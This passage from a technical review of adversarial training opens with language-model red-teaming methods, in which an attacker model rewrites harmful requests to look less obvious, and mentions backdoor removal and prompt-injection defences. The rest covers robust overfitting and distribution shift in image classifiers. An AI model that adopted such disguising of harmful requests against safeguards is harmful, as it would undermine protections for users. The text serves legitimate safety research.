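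Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model for both roles. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

1. The model receives a harmful or a harmless request and, as the attacker, rewrites it. A harmful request should become less obvious, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
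2. The same model, as the defender, responds without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A separate classifier judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal.
4. The defender earns a reward for a harmless response and another for refusing exactly when the request is harmful. The attacker gets the opposite rewards, plus a bonus for keeping the request's original intent.
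5. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt, as judged by a reward model that scores refusals at zero. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. The attacker cannot lower that score by switching to another prompt, so no prompt gives a negative score.

This theorem doesn't rule out a useless defender. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful requests, for which no response scores above zero, and the defender refuses everything. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. The harmless requests in step 1 and the reward for answering them are meant to prevent this. The bonus for keeping the original intent stops the attacker from turning all the harmless requests into harmful ones, but it also makes the game in the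 experiments not exactly zero-sum.

Self-play also helped keep the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, its attacks were varied at first but then converged on a few themes, whatever request it had to rewrite. A fixed opponent does nothing to prevent this mode collapse. When the defender kept learning too, the attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity in meaning.

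Self-RedTeam was tested on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On models that had already had safety training, it lowered the success rate of attacks by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks.

Training on the game's rewards alone can make the model worse at ordinary conversation. To counter this, Liu and colleagues mix in ordinary training on responses the model itself produced, and add a penalty for moving far from a reference version of the model. Because the attacker and defender share one set of weights, every update for the attacker also changes the defender, which the usual two-player theory does not allow for. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the two roles' rewards separately.

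Other designs keep the attacker and defender separate. *MAGIC* (2026) uses an even mix of harmful and harmless requests. It gives the attacker some initial training, then trains the two in turn, freezing one while the other learns. RARL uses the same alternating schedule, so the length of each phase may matter here too, although the linear-quadratic results don't extend to language models.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train separate attacker and defender models at the same time in a game that is not zero-sum, so saddle-point guarantees do not apply. They base rewards on comparisons between pairs of responses instead of scoring each one, which may make the rewards harder to exploit. They report that the defender becomes more helpful and harder to attack, and that the attacker can also be used to test other models.

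### Keeping past opponents

A learner that trains only against the current opponent can forget how to handle earlier ones, and the opponent can then return to an old strategy. In the stain game, best replies make the learner jump between 0 and 1 forever. If the learner instead trains on all the stains the adversary has supplied so far, its best θ is their average, and the adversary always answers with the end of the scale further from θ. If the adversary starts with a dark slide and breaks ties by choosing dark, θ is 0.505 after 99 rounds and keeps approaching the right answer, 1/2.

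Neural fictitious self-play applies this idea to networks by training each player against the opponent's average past behaviour. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares it with RARL on a driving task. The test freezes each driving policy and trains a new adversary against it. One policy from fictitious self-play never failed, while the RARL policies did about as well as ordinary ones. But that policy was also trained in a game that was not zero-sum, and the paper attributes the improvement to this change, so it remains unclear how much training against past behaviour helps.

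A population of adversaries doesn't help if they all have the wrong objective. Dennis and colleagues also trained agents against a population of return-minimising adversaries, and these agents could solve no more complex mazes than agents trained on random levels could. ReMiDi instead preserves what the learner knows about earlier adversaries by fixing its behaviour on their levels. Beukman and colleagues suggest that occasional practice on old levels would be more practical. For language models, Liu and colleagues cite work by Wang and others that trains a population of opponents as a defence against prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in text that a model processes.

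### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training avoids writing prompts altogether. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; h(x) + δ, y)]

Here h(x) is the set of activations that a prompt x produces at the chosen layer, and y is the desired response. Because activations are continuous, the adversary can use gradients again, and the inner maximisation is the same kind of search as for images with a fixed limit on the change.

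The method has the same problems as that search. Its limit ε is also hard to interpret, because some perturbed activations correspond to no prompt. Training on them may protect the model against attacks nobody has written yet, or it may use capacity on states that never occur.

AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists latent adversarial training as a possible alternative to ordinary adversarial training, which can generalise poorly and reduce a model's usefulness. It cites Jermyn (2022) and Sheshadri et al. (2024). Its problems for researchers include whether such methods can reliably remove backdoors planted through poisoned data, or resist types of attack left out of training.

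### How close to equilibrium training must get

AISI also points out that guarantees stated for an equilibrium hold only if training converges sufficiently. It makes this point about scalable oversight, which uses AI to help judge work that people cannot easily check, but the same condition applies to the theorems for PAIRED and Self-RedTeam.

The Self-RedTeam argument can be used to bound how often the defender responds harmfully when training only comes close to equilibrium. Suppose harmful responses score −1 and refusals 0, and neither player could gain more than 0.05 by changing its own behavior. The defender's score is then at least −0.05, because it could score 0 by always refusing. Switching to any single prompt would lower that score by at most another 0.05, so the defender's average score on any prompt is at least −0.1. It could still respond harmfully to some prompt one time in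 ten.

A bound on how much the attacker could gain has to cover every prompt, including those the trained attacker has never tried. Small gradients for both players do not establish this bound, because a better attack may lie far from the current one. Developers can freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, as Pinto and colleagues did with their robots. If the new attacker succeeds, training had not converged sufficiently, but if it fails, a stronger attacker might still succeed.

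## Whether a stable training run gives robustness on new distributions

A flat loss curve describes the game between the learner and one particular adversary, but the developer of the tumour network wants to know the loss at the next hospital. Three gaps separate the curve from that loss, and each needs different evidence.

### Four terms that bound the loss on a new distribution

Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, start from a simple identity: the worst-case loss on the true distribution equals the worst-case loss on the training sample plus the difference between them. Allowing for an imperfect adversary and a new distribution Q adds two more terms:

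1. At the end of training, the learner has some average loss on the data its adversary supplies. This is the measured loss.
2. The adversary may have missed something worse. Its shortfall is the true worst-case loss over the ambiguity set around the training sample, minus the measured loss.
3. The training sample is only a sample. The sampling error is Φ(θ), the worst-case loss over the ambiguity set U around the true distribution P, minus the worst-case loss around the sample. Together, the first three terms add up to exactly Φ(θ).
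4. Q may lie outside U. Let Q′ be the member of U closest to Q. The loss on Q′ is at most Φ(θ). If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance between images, and images keep their labels, the loss on Q exceeds the loss on Q′ by at most K times the Wasserstein distance between them.

Therefore

loss on Q ≤ measured loss + shortfall + sampling error + K · distance(Q, U)

Here are invented numbers for two runs of the tumour network, one with a strong adversary and one with a weak one:

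| | Strong adversary | Weak adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Shortfall | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Sampling error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Outside the set (K = 2, distance 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bound on the loss at the new hospital | 0.65 | 0.90 |

A training plot shows only the measured loss, so the run with the weak adversary looks three times as good. It probably looks steadier too, because an adversary that barely changes the data barely changes the learner's objective. If the adversary does nothing, training is ordinary minimisation, so it can't cycle and its "worst-case" loss is the ordinary loss.

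Both kinds of misleading stability occurred in the stain game. When GDA drove the learner and the adversary to the darkest stain, the measured loss was 0 and the shortfall was 1. When the adversary could only reweight stains between 0.3 and 0.6, the measured loss was 0.0225 and there was no shortfall. A hospital with stain 1 is 0.4 outside that range. Between 0.6 and 1, the loss changes by at most 1.1 per unit of stain, so the hospital's loss is at most 0.0225 + 0.4 × 1.1, or about 0.46. Its actual loss is 0.30.

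A convergence theorem can therefore help with the measured loss and, if it covers the adversary's global maximum, with the shortfall. The sampling error and the distance to Q need other arguments. The bound also fails under concept shift, because the loss can rise when pathologists label the same image differently, even if the images don't change.

### Testing with an adversary that the learner has not met

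The developer can find a lower bound on the shortfall by attacking the frozen learner with a stronger adversary that was not used in training. If the new adversary raises the weak run's loss from 0.10 to 0.45, the shortfall was at least 0.35. This bound is reliable only if both adversaries search the same ambiguity set. Otherwise, the higher loss may come from data that the first adversary was not allowed to use.

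AutoAttack has become the common held-out test of robustness to small changes to images. It combines attacks that use the network's gradients with attacks that use only its outputs. An earlier large study found that almost all the robustness figures reported in the original papers fell when the models were tested with AutoAttack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted it for a public ranking of robust classifiers because researchers often overestimated the robustness of their own models. They also invite attacks tailored to particular defences, since developers may design defences around AutoAttack.

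A held-out attack can change which method looks best. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with a large network. Under a 20-step PGD attack, MLCAT kept 64.7% accuracy and their own method, ReBAT, kept 59.6%. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 54.7% and 54.8%. MLCAT's five-point lead under PGD came from images for which adversarial examples existed but PGD failed to find them.

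Two versions of the same attack can give different error rates for the same network. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports a 42.3% error rate for one network under another group's 20-step PGD and 43.2% under its own implementation. Differences of about a percentage point between papers may therefore come from the attack rather than the defence.

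### Sampling error and the choice of update rule

The sampling error depends on how sensitive the trained learner is to the particular examples it saw. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) uses algorithmic stability to bound this error. It proves that if replacing one training example changes the learner's expected loss by at most ε, for every test example and every choice of the adversary, then the expected sampling error is also at most ε.

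The argument comes from ordinary learning, where a training example differs from a fresh one only in that the learner has trained on it. If training on an example makes little difference to the learner's loss on it, the average loss on training data must be close to the average loss on fresh data. Min-max training complicates this because the worst-case adversary depends on the trained learner, so it also changes when an example is replaced. In Ozdaglar and colleagues' restatement, the theorem holds unchanged if the adversary chooses separately for each example. If the adversary has parameters shared across examples and a strongly concave objective, the bound grows by a factor of about κ, the ratio of smoothness to curvature.

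Plain GDA with a constant step size can do badly here even on a convex-concave game. Take the loss θ(z − ψ), where z is a data value, and let z̄ be the average of the n training values. The steps are

θ′ = θ − η(z̄ − ψ)

ψ′ = ψ − ηθ

The saddle point on the training data is θ = 0, ψ = z̄. This is the game xy with its centre moved to z̄, so each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + η²). Replacing one example moves z̄ by an amount of order 1/n, and the difference between two runs that differ only in that example then grows by the same factor at every step. With η = 0.02, the initial difference grows about 55-fold in 20,000 steps and about 22,000-fold in 50,000. A larger training set reduces the initial difference but doesn't slow its growth.

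Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that this exponential growth is the worst possible for GDA on smooth convex-concave games, apart from constants. They also ran the example with 1,000 training points in 50 dimensions, using random batches and a limit on the size of both players' parameters. With GDA, the sampling error grew exponentially for about 15,000 steps, until the parameters reached the limit, and then oscillated with an amplitude of about 6.2. With the proximal point method, the error stayed below 0.5 for all 20,000 steps.

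For the proximal method, the bound on the sampling error grows only in proportion to T/n after T steps. The average learner's excess loss on the training data falls as 1/T, so the sum of the two is smallest, at order 1/√n, when T is of order √n. With a hundred times as many examples, the developer can train ten times as long and expect a tenth of the excess loss. If the loss is strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in ψ, the curvature that stops GDA from spiralling also limits its sampling error, which stays of order 1/n with small steps, however long GDA runs.

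#### Simultaneous steps or a full inner maximisation

For deep learners, Farnia and Ozdaglar compare GDA with GDmax, which solves the inner maximisation completely before each learner step. They assume a nonconvex learner, a strongly concave adversary, random batches, and step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t. With κ = 100 and equal step sizes for the two players, one typical setting of the constants gives a bound that grows as T^0.67 for GDA and as T^0.98 for GDmax. After 10,000 steps, these factors are about 460 and 8,400.

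GDA keeps this advantage only while the adversary's step size is less than κ²/4 times the learner's. The proofs that GDA converges from any starting point use a ratio of order κ² between the two step sizes. A developer who raises the adversary's step size to guarantee convergence may therefore weaken the guarantee on sampling error. Both results concern upper bounds, and real runs may behave better than either bound suggests.

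If the adversary's objective is not concave, GDA still has a bound that shrinks as 1/n, but GDmax has no such bound. The global worst case can change abruptly when the learner changes slightly, so replacing one training example may lead training to a very different solution.

The experiments used GANs, where the discriminator is the maximising player. In one version, the discriminator took one step per generator step. In the other, it took 100 steps with a learning rate five times as high. On both CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity faces, the single-step version had nearly the same loss on training and test images. With 100 steps, a considerable gap opened after about 30,000 iterations, though the higher learning rate may also have contributed.

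These results suggest a trade-off between two terms of the bound in robust training. A more thorough inner maximisation reduces the shortfall, but it may also let the adversary exploit chance patterns in the training sample.

### When the usual measure misses a poor learner

Ozdaglar and colleagues turn that last possibility into an objection to the measure itself. In their example, the learner picks θ between 0 and 1, and the true worst-case loss is ½θ² − θ. The best choice is θ = 1, with a loss of −0.5. The data contain only noise with mean zero, which an adversary can't exploit on average. In a finite sample, though, the noise doesn't cancel exactly. The adversary exploits the remainder, and the worst-case loss on the sample becomes

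½θ² − θ + (s²/2)θ

where s is the sum of the noise values. The spread of s is about 1 however many examples there are.

If s = 1, the learner picks θ = 0.5, where the loss on the sample is −0.125. Its true worst-case loss is lower, at −0.375, so the sampling error is −0.25. But this true loss is still 0.125 higher than at θ = 1. Averaged over samples, the excess is about 0.135, and more data doesn't reduce it.

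The four-term bound still holds in this case, but it doesn't show that training missed a better learner because the adversary exploited a pattern that exists only in the sample. Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore measure the primal gap, which is the learner's worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any learner could achieve. The gap is 0 on the sample above but 0.125 on the true distribution, which shows that a better learner was available.

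The example is artificial because the adversary's range grows in proportion to the number of examples, whereas a developer would normally keep the ambiguity set fixed or shrink it. It still shows which adversaries need this check. If an adversary perturbs each image separately, the game becomes ordinary minimisation of a harder loss. The lowest loss on a sample is then on average no higher than the lowest true loss, so the usual measure is adequate. This inequality is not guaranteed for an adversary with shared parameters, such as a generator or a set of group weights.

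GDA can do better than GDmax here. Starting from zero, one GDA step of size 1 takes the learner to the correct answer, θ = 1, while one GDmax step takes it to the wrong answer. GDA's adversary needs on the order of n² further steps to reach its best response, so stopping early leaves the learner almost unaffected by the noise.

### Robust overfitting

Image classifiers show a large sampling error in practice. Rice and colleagues trained networks against PGD and tracked the robust error, the share of images that a network misclassifies under attack. On training images it kept falling. On test images it reached its lowest point shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate and then rose for the rest of the run. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives the robust error on test images, in per cent:

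| Dataset | Limit on the attack | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The ImageNet figure for the end of training had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across the last epochs. In ordinary training, by contrast, the test error of a large network usually keeps improving or levels off. Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting because the adversary still finds errors on test images, though it finds fewer and fewer on training images.

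The discovery changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. The apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training, for example, came from stopping at the right time. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training did as well when they kept the network from the best point of the run. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

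A developer can choose when to stop training without using the test set. Holding back 1,000 training images as a validation set gave a robust error of 46.9% on a smaller network, compared with 46.7% at the best point in hindsight. Penalties on the weights and two forms of data augmentation all ended with robust errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the error fell to 40.2% at the best point, but it fluctuated too much to use the final network safely.

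#### A game that loses its balance

Wang and colleagues explain robust overfitting as a loss of balance between the learner and the attacker. With a constant learning rate, their runs settled into a balance and did not overfit. Overfitting began as soon as they cut the learning rate, regardless of the epoch. They argue that smaller steps let the learner memorise the perturbations on its training images, which it could not do before. To test this, they collected attacked images that a network had misclassified at epoch 60. Later versions of the network classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate stayed constant, but most of them correctly after a cut.

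Memorising the attack's patterns fails to improve robustness and also makes the network easier to attack. Suppose the attack adds a faint dog-like pattern to a picture of a cat, and the network memorises that this pattern means "cat". At test time, an attacker can add the same pattern to a picture of a dog and get the answer "cat". Consistent with this account, where the network had mistaken one class for another on training images, it later made the opposite mistake on test images.

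Overfitting worsens as the attack gets stronger, but only up to a point. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* shows that overfitting is mild at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and more severe at 8/255. Wang and colleagues found that it peaks at about 10/255 and then declines, because a very strong adversary produces perturbations that even the slower learner can't memorise.

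Their remedy, ReBAT, cuts the learning rate less sharply and keeps the network's predictions close to those of a moving average of its own weights. A second version also strengthens the attack after the cut. These are accuracies under AutoAttack for a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.5 | 42.3 |
| PGD, keeping averaged weights | 49.9 | 43.8 |
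| ReBAT | 51.1 | 51.2 |
| ReBAT with a stronger attack after the cut | 51.5 | 51.4 |

Weight averaging alone raised peak robustness but did not prevent the decline, because the averaged weights eventually deteriorate along with the network. ReBAT almost eliminated the decline. The stronger attack added little robustness and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three points.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, one that early stopping and weight averaging only partly fix. It also reports that robust accuracy depends on network size much more than ordinary accuracy does, so some developers now train a large robust network and use its outputs to train a smaller one.

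All these test images come from the same distribution as the training images. A perfect fix would remove most of the sampling error, but it would not reduce the difference between the training distribution and that of a new hospital.

### What adversarial training gains on shifted data

Adversarial training against tiny pixel changes could still help on larger, accidental shifts if it made the network rely on sturdier features. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) takes this view, arguing that training on hard examples gives smoother decision boundaries that are less sensitive to shifts in the input. It cites FreeLB, a method of perturbing a language model's inputs that improved generalisation in most of the cases tested.

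A recent medical test gives the idea some support. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks on five small-image datasets, including tissue patches (PathMNIST) and retinal scans (OctMNIST). They tuned ordinary and adversarial training separately and gave both the same modern refinements. Then they tested the networks on the original test images and on copies with noise, blur, changed contrast and other corruptions. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over the classes:

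| Dataset and training | Original test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.6 | 24.9 |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.1 | 45.8 |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.9 | 27.7 |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.6 | 60.9 |

Adversarial training scored 10 to 12 points lower on the original images of these two datasets and 21 to 33 points higher on the corrupted ones. It did better on corrupted images in every dataset except one, a set of chest X-rays.

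Mouton and colleagues attribute the pattern to nonrobust features, which are faint cues that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. To show that such features exist, they altered each training image slightly until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a human, the images looked unchanged and mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images classified 59% of the original tissue patches correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Ordinary training uses nonrobust features because they work on familiar data, but corruption destroys them.

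The corruptions in the tumour study are artificial, and none of the images came from a new hospital. The study also didn't train any network on corrupted copies of its training images, which takes less computation than training against an adversary and might have closed much of the gap, as Mouton and colleagues acknowledge. The adversarially trained network's 46% accuracy on corrupted tissue patches is nearly double the ordinary network's, but still far too low for clinical use.

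#### When an attack strengthens a misleading cue

A feature that withstands adversarial perturbations may not be the one that determines the label. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a linear classifier with two input features: a core feature, which always determines the label, and a spurious one, which usually agrees with it. The effect of the perturbations on distribution robustness depends on which feature separates the classes more clearly.

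Suppose the core feature averages +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue, while the stain averages +2 and −2, with equal spread. An attack that can shift each feature by up to 0.5 reduces these averages to ±0.5 for the core feature and ±1.5 for the stain. The stain was twice as informative as the core feature and is now three times as informative, so a classifier trained on the attacked data relies on it more. If the core feature were the more informative one, the attack would instead make the classifier rely more on the core feature.

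The paper also finds that when the cue agrees with the label often but not nearly always, attacks with a separate limit on each feature reduce reliance on the cue for many combinations of clarity. In the experiments, full adversarial training behaved much like the simplified two-step version that the theory covers. All the data were synthetic, so the size of the effect in real images remains unknown. However, if the tumour network's malignant samples came mostly from a hospital with a strong dye, training against pixel changes could make the network depend more on the dye.

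#### Natural shifts, more data and pretraining

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes several alternative ImageNet test sets that researchers usually use to test photograph classifiers for natural shift. ImageNet-V2, the mildest, contains new photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as the originals. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R contains other non-photographic renditions, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that standard classifiers find hard. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that accuracy falls by roughly 11 to 14% even on ImageNet-V2, while the ranking of models stays much the same.

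The survey also reports that much of the apparent progress on corrupted images follows progress on clean ones. The medical results don't fit that explanation, because adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images while lowering it on the originals. But the finding explains why it is hard for adversarial training to come out ahead on mild natural shifts, since it must first make up for its lower accuracy on familiar data.

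*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found that a stable training run generally didn't give robustness on new distributions. For a given architecture, models that resisted attacks better were less robust to natural shifts. Pretraining on more data, or with self-supervised learning (which needs no labels), significantly improved robustness to natural shifts. These results predate the latest training methods. The 2026 studies of medical and synthetic data do not overturn them, because neither tests a natural shift.

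A smaller result from *Generalist++* (2025) is consistent with the trade-off. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a large network trained only on attacked images scored 42.1%, while one trained with a combination of attacks and ordinary training scored 46.4%. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the two methods scored the same. This shows that adding ordinary training to attack training can help, but not whether attack training itself helps, because the comparison doesn't include a network given only ordinary training.

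More data and pretraining reduce the distance to Q directly, by bringing images from more sources into training. They don't remove it, since most of the pretrained pathology models tested in 2025 still encoded which medical centre an image came from.

#### Choosing the adversary for the shift

These results concern adversaries with small pixel limits, whose ambiguity sets contain few natural shifts. The distance term shrinks when the adversary's changes are closer to the expected shift. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes learning a generative model of one kind of natural variation from data and letting the adversary search over that model's settings. It reports robustness to stronger versions of the variation than the training data contained, and that the same generative model can be reused on new datasets. GAS-DRO's results also suggest that adversaries closer to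 the expected shift help, though its learners were very small. Adversaries that only reweight groups, by contrast, cannot produce images outside the training set.

The developer can estimate the distance term by leaving each hospital out of training in turn and testing on it. This gives only five estimates, and a new hospital may be more unusual than any of the five. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) shows that a model that does better than another under one degree of shift can lose its advantage when the same shift gets only slightly stronger, including among large pretrained models. A test with recoloured slides should therefore cover a range of stain strengths, including some beyond anything in the five hospitals, because testing at a single strength could rank two networks in the wrong order.
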